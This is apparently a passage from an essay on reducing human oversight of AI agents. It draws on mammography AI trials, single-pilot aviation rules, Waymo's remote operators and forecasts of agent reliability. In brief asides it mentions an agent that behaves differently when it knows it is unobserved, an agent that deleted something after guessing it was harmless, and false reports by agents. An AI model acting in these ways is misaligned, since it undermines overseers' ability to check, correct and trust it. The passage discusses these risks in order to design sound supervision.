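The bound applies to the agent and the work that produced the record, and both change. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the wholesaler would finish its ten-week trial of one model just as the next arrived, and a ten-year trial would span nearly 50 models.

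A newer model is usually better on average, but it can fail where the old one succeeded. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an old and a new version of Transpara, a commercial AI system that gives mammograms a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Both versions scored 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme, in which radiologists had found 737 cancers. The old version gave the top score to 642 of these cancers and the new version to 689. But 11 cancers that had the top score from the old version got a lower score from the new one, and in three of those both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among 200 other cancers, which had come to light between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

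A change in working conditions can have a similar effect without any update. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram. The wholesaler could have the same problem if it started quoting in euros.

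The wholesaler can recover part of a track record for a new model by replaying old work. If it keeps 1,000 past quotations with their correct prices, it can run them through the new model before anyone relies on it, as Larsen and colleagues did with old mammograms. This test is inexpensive and finds mistakes that the previous model didn't make. It can't cover kinds of request that the wholesaler has never received, and it gives little protection against an attacker, who will try something new.

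### Earned autonomy

Under earned autonomy, a company widens what an agent may do unsupervised as its record on that kind of task accumulates. Utah's prescription pilot works this way, with physicians moving from advance approval to later review. For the wholesaler's quotations, a scheme might have three stages:

1. A colleague approves every quotation until 1,000 have gone through without a mistake.
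2. Quotations wait an hour in an outbox, and she checks a quarter of them.
3. Quotations go out at once, and she checks two a day afterwards, chosen at random.

Orders above some amount would need approval at every stage.

Any reduction in supervision has to be limited to one kind of task, done by one version of the model with one set of instructions and permissions. As with Google's Team Agent, an agent's good record on quotations is weak evidence of how well it will handle contracts.

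After a change of model, the agent should return to at least the first stage's level of checking for a while. Suppose an update raises its failure rate to 5%, or one wrong quotation a day. If the colleague checks two quotations a day and catches 60% of mistakes, she will take about 17 working days on average to find one. By then the wholesaler will have lost about $170,000. If she checks all 20, she will usually find one within two days.

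The random checks shouldn't stop altogether, because the company would then stop adding to the agent's record. They also need to be unpredictable, because an agent that can tell when someone is checking may behave differently when nobody is. Some failures should count more than others. Even one false report may justify starting again, because unlike a wrong price, it casts doubt on every trial the company had counted as clean.

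A fair objection is that the scheme costs more than it saves. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000, the wholesaler loses $24 on each of the 1,000 checks in the first stage, or $24,000 in total, to learn that it didn't need them. It recovers this over roughly the next 1,000 unchecked quotations, which take about another ten weeks. If a new model arrives by then and the trial restarts, the scheme barely breaks even. A firm in that position might do better to keep one model for longer, or to spend the money on replays and automatic checks.

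### From two radiologists to one

Medicine offers a good example of an organisation using evidence to justify fewer human checks. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

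The AI-supported readings found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and did not increase false alarms. They also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

The main test was how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings, since those are the ones that screening missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to count screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%, but the uncertainty ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. So a trial of more than 100,000 women, which took nearly five years from first enrolment to final results, was only just large enough to pass. By then ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, had been selling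 a newer version for over a year.

The trial supports fewer readers rather than none, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. In Larsen and colleagues' study, the new version of Transpara gave 80,483 of the Norwegian examinations a low risk score, and radiologists had found ten cancers among them. If nobody had read those images, the programme would have saved about 161,000 readings and missed the ten cancers, at least until the women's next screening or first symptoms. With the old version, it would have missed 32. Some health services might one day accept the newer figure, particularly if the radiologists' time would find more cancers elsewhere. But they would have to decide how much a missed cancer matters, and they can't do that from the success rate alone.

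### The second pilot

Airlines have so far kept their second pilot. European rules require two pilots for all passenger jets, and for other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with better automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and concluded that, at least with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be.

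The reasons are mostly about people. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, considered solo stretches of 120 to 150 minutes. European guidance already lets a pilot nap at the controls for no more than 45 minutes. Earlier studies suggest that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, so a pilot woken because the other has fallen ill may still be groggy when taking over. In simulators, crews who had to end a solo stretch early found it hard to work as a team again. However, the tests found no effect of grogginess on how well they flew, and one test had few participants.

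EASA found the case for flying with one pilot unproven, though it did not find the practice unsafe. It leaves the proof to those who want the change, who must first show that new cockpit technology helps on ordinary flights with two pilots. An employer can treat an AI agent the same way, by letting it make decisions while people still check every one, and measuring how often those people would have had to step in.

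The comparison with agents is loose in one respect, since the second pilot also watches the first. But a recent American case shows what can happen after a regulator relaxes a rule. For years, the Federal Aviation Administration granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. In September 2026 it stopped granting them and said it would withdraw the rest, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The agency's review had found incomplete records, training that broke the exemptions' terms and falsified pilot checks. Of 14 organisations holding one type of exemption, 13 lost it or failed to get it extended.

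The agency also found that these jets had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft, when both were flown by one pilot. That comparison can't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The broken conditions are the stronger evidence for the agency's decision. The agency had allowed less supervision in the cockpit in return for careful training and checking on the ground, and much of the checking was poor. The same could easily happen at a company that gives an agent more freedom on condition that somebody checks a sample of its work.

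### Driverless taxis

The taxi industry has gone furthest in removing human supervisors. A safety driver was sitting in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. By September 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running commercial taxis with nobody at the wheel in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

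Waymo still has remote staff on call. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unexpected construction zone, it can send them a question and then use or reject the answer, much as Fong and colleagues' robot did in 1999, but they don't drive the car. A separate team within the 70 deals with collisions and the police. Other companies had moved more slowly. Tesla's taxis still carried human monitors at that time, according to Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*.

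This arrangement suits a car better than it suits most office agents, because a car that is unsure can generally slow down or pull over while it waits. It also depends on the system recognising that it needs help. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion was harmless, so it would not have asked.

Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, though critics dispute such comparisons. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated, in line with the rule of three, that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more often than American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so 127 million miles provide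 a good deal of evidence about injuries but little about deaths. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so the results don't measure the safety of any single version.

A fleet can provide this evidence because its cars do the same job all day and crashes are easy to notice. The research manager's agent deals with the funder a few dozen times a year, and she may never hear about it when one of those exchanges goes badly.

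### Extending OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks can be used to estimate roughly when agents might reach a high success rate. The table extends the change that OpenAI reported between March and October 2026 at a constant monthly rate, measured in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. Using log odds keeps the projected rate below 100%, which a straight line through the percentages would eventually pass.

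| | Two-to-four-hour tasks | Four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds in March | −1.21 | −1.90 |
| Log-odds in October | −0.16 | −0.62 |
| Rise per month | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Months from October to 99% (log-odds 4.60) | 32 | 28 |
| Date | Mid-2029 | Early 2029 |

On these lines, agents would become more reliable at the longer tasks than at the shorter ones from about December 2027, which is hard to believe. Agents started with a lower success rate on the longer tasks but improved faster at them, and the method assumes that this will continue.

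Small errors in the measured rate also change the date. If the true March rate for the shorter tasks was 26% rather than 23%, the date moves to late 2029, and if it was 20%, it moves to January. OpenAI has warned that researchers changed what they delegated over those months, which could easily account for a three-point difference. And if 2% of requests are impossible or the classifier misjudges them, the measured rate can't pass 98% however good the agents get.

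So the dates are an illustration, and nobody should plan around them. But they show how long the final gains could take even with steady progress. On the line for the shorter tasks, going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 15 months.

Recent forecasts that extend trends in AI have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra expected more than 100. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, overstated by more than a hundred times the length of real research task that agents can now do with 80% success. Both can be right, because Cotra was forecasting results on a set of well-defined tasks, while Naam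 was measuring work inside companies, which employers have more reason to care about.

Even a hundredfold error is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if horizons double every four months and nearly four years at METR's long-run pace.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by about two decades.

| Who | What they predict | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
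| Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people do | A 50% chance by 2028 |
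| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI is a system on general sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts' middle estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

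Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he said it included physical skill and inventing a theory like general relativity. So a looser definition can't explain why his date is some 20 years earlier. In January he was also predicting five to ten years. By October he was predicting two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article adds that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. An estimate that moves by several years in nine months is a poor basis for a staffing plan.

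According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg told the Financial Times in September that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance. He also said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved AGI, though executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently made that claim.

None of these is a forecast that supervision will end. Most are about what AI will be able to do and offer little information about how often it will fail. A system could meet the panel's definition by outperforming excellent professionals on 90% of their tasks while doing badly at the other 10%. In the panel's one forecast about reliability, experts expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. Both groups may well be too cautious, since Claude Mythos Preview came close in May to the level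 they expected only by the end of the year. But at an 80% success rate, the wholesaler's $30 check would still be worthwhile, because it would save $1,200 on average each time.

Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI comes closer to what a supervisor needs. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that a system would first have to pass tests of every typical human cognitive task. Teams with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. That would be far better evidence than a high average score, because the teams would be looking for the rare failures that a system with a clean record can still have. Passing would still show only that the system is as able as most people, whom employers already supervise.

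OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" by March 2028. It says it has already built a research intern that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target, they may be checking much less of the code, but the company has set no date for handing over those decisions.
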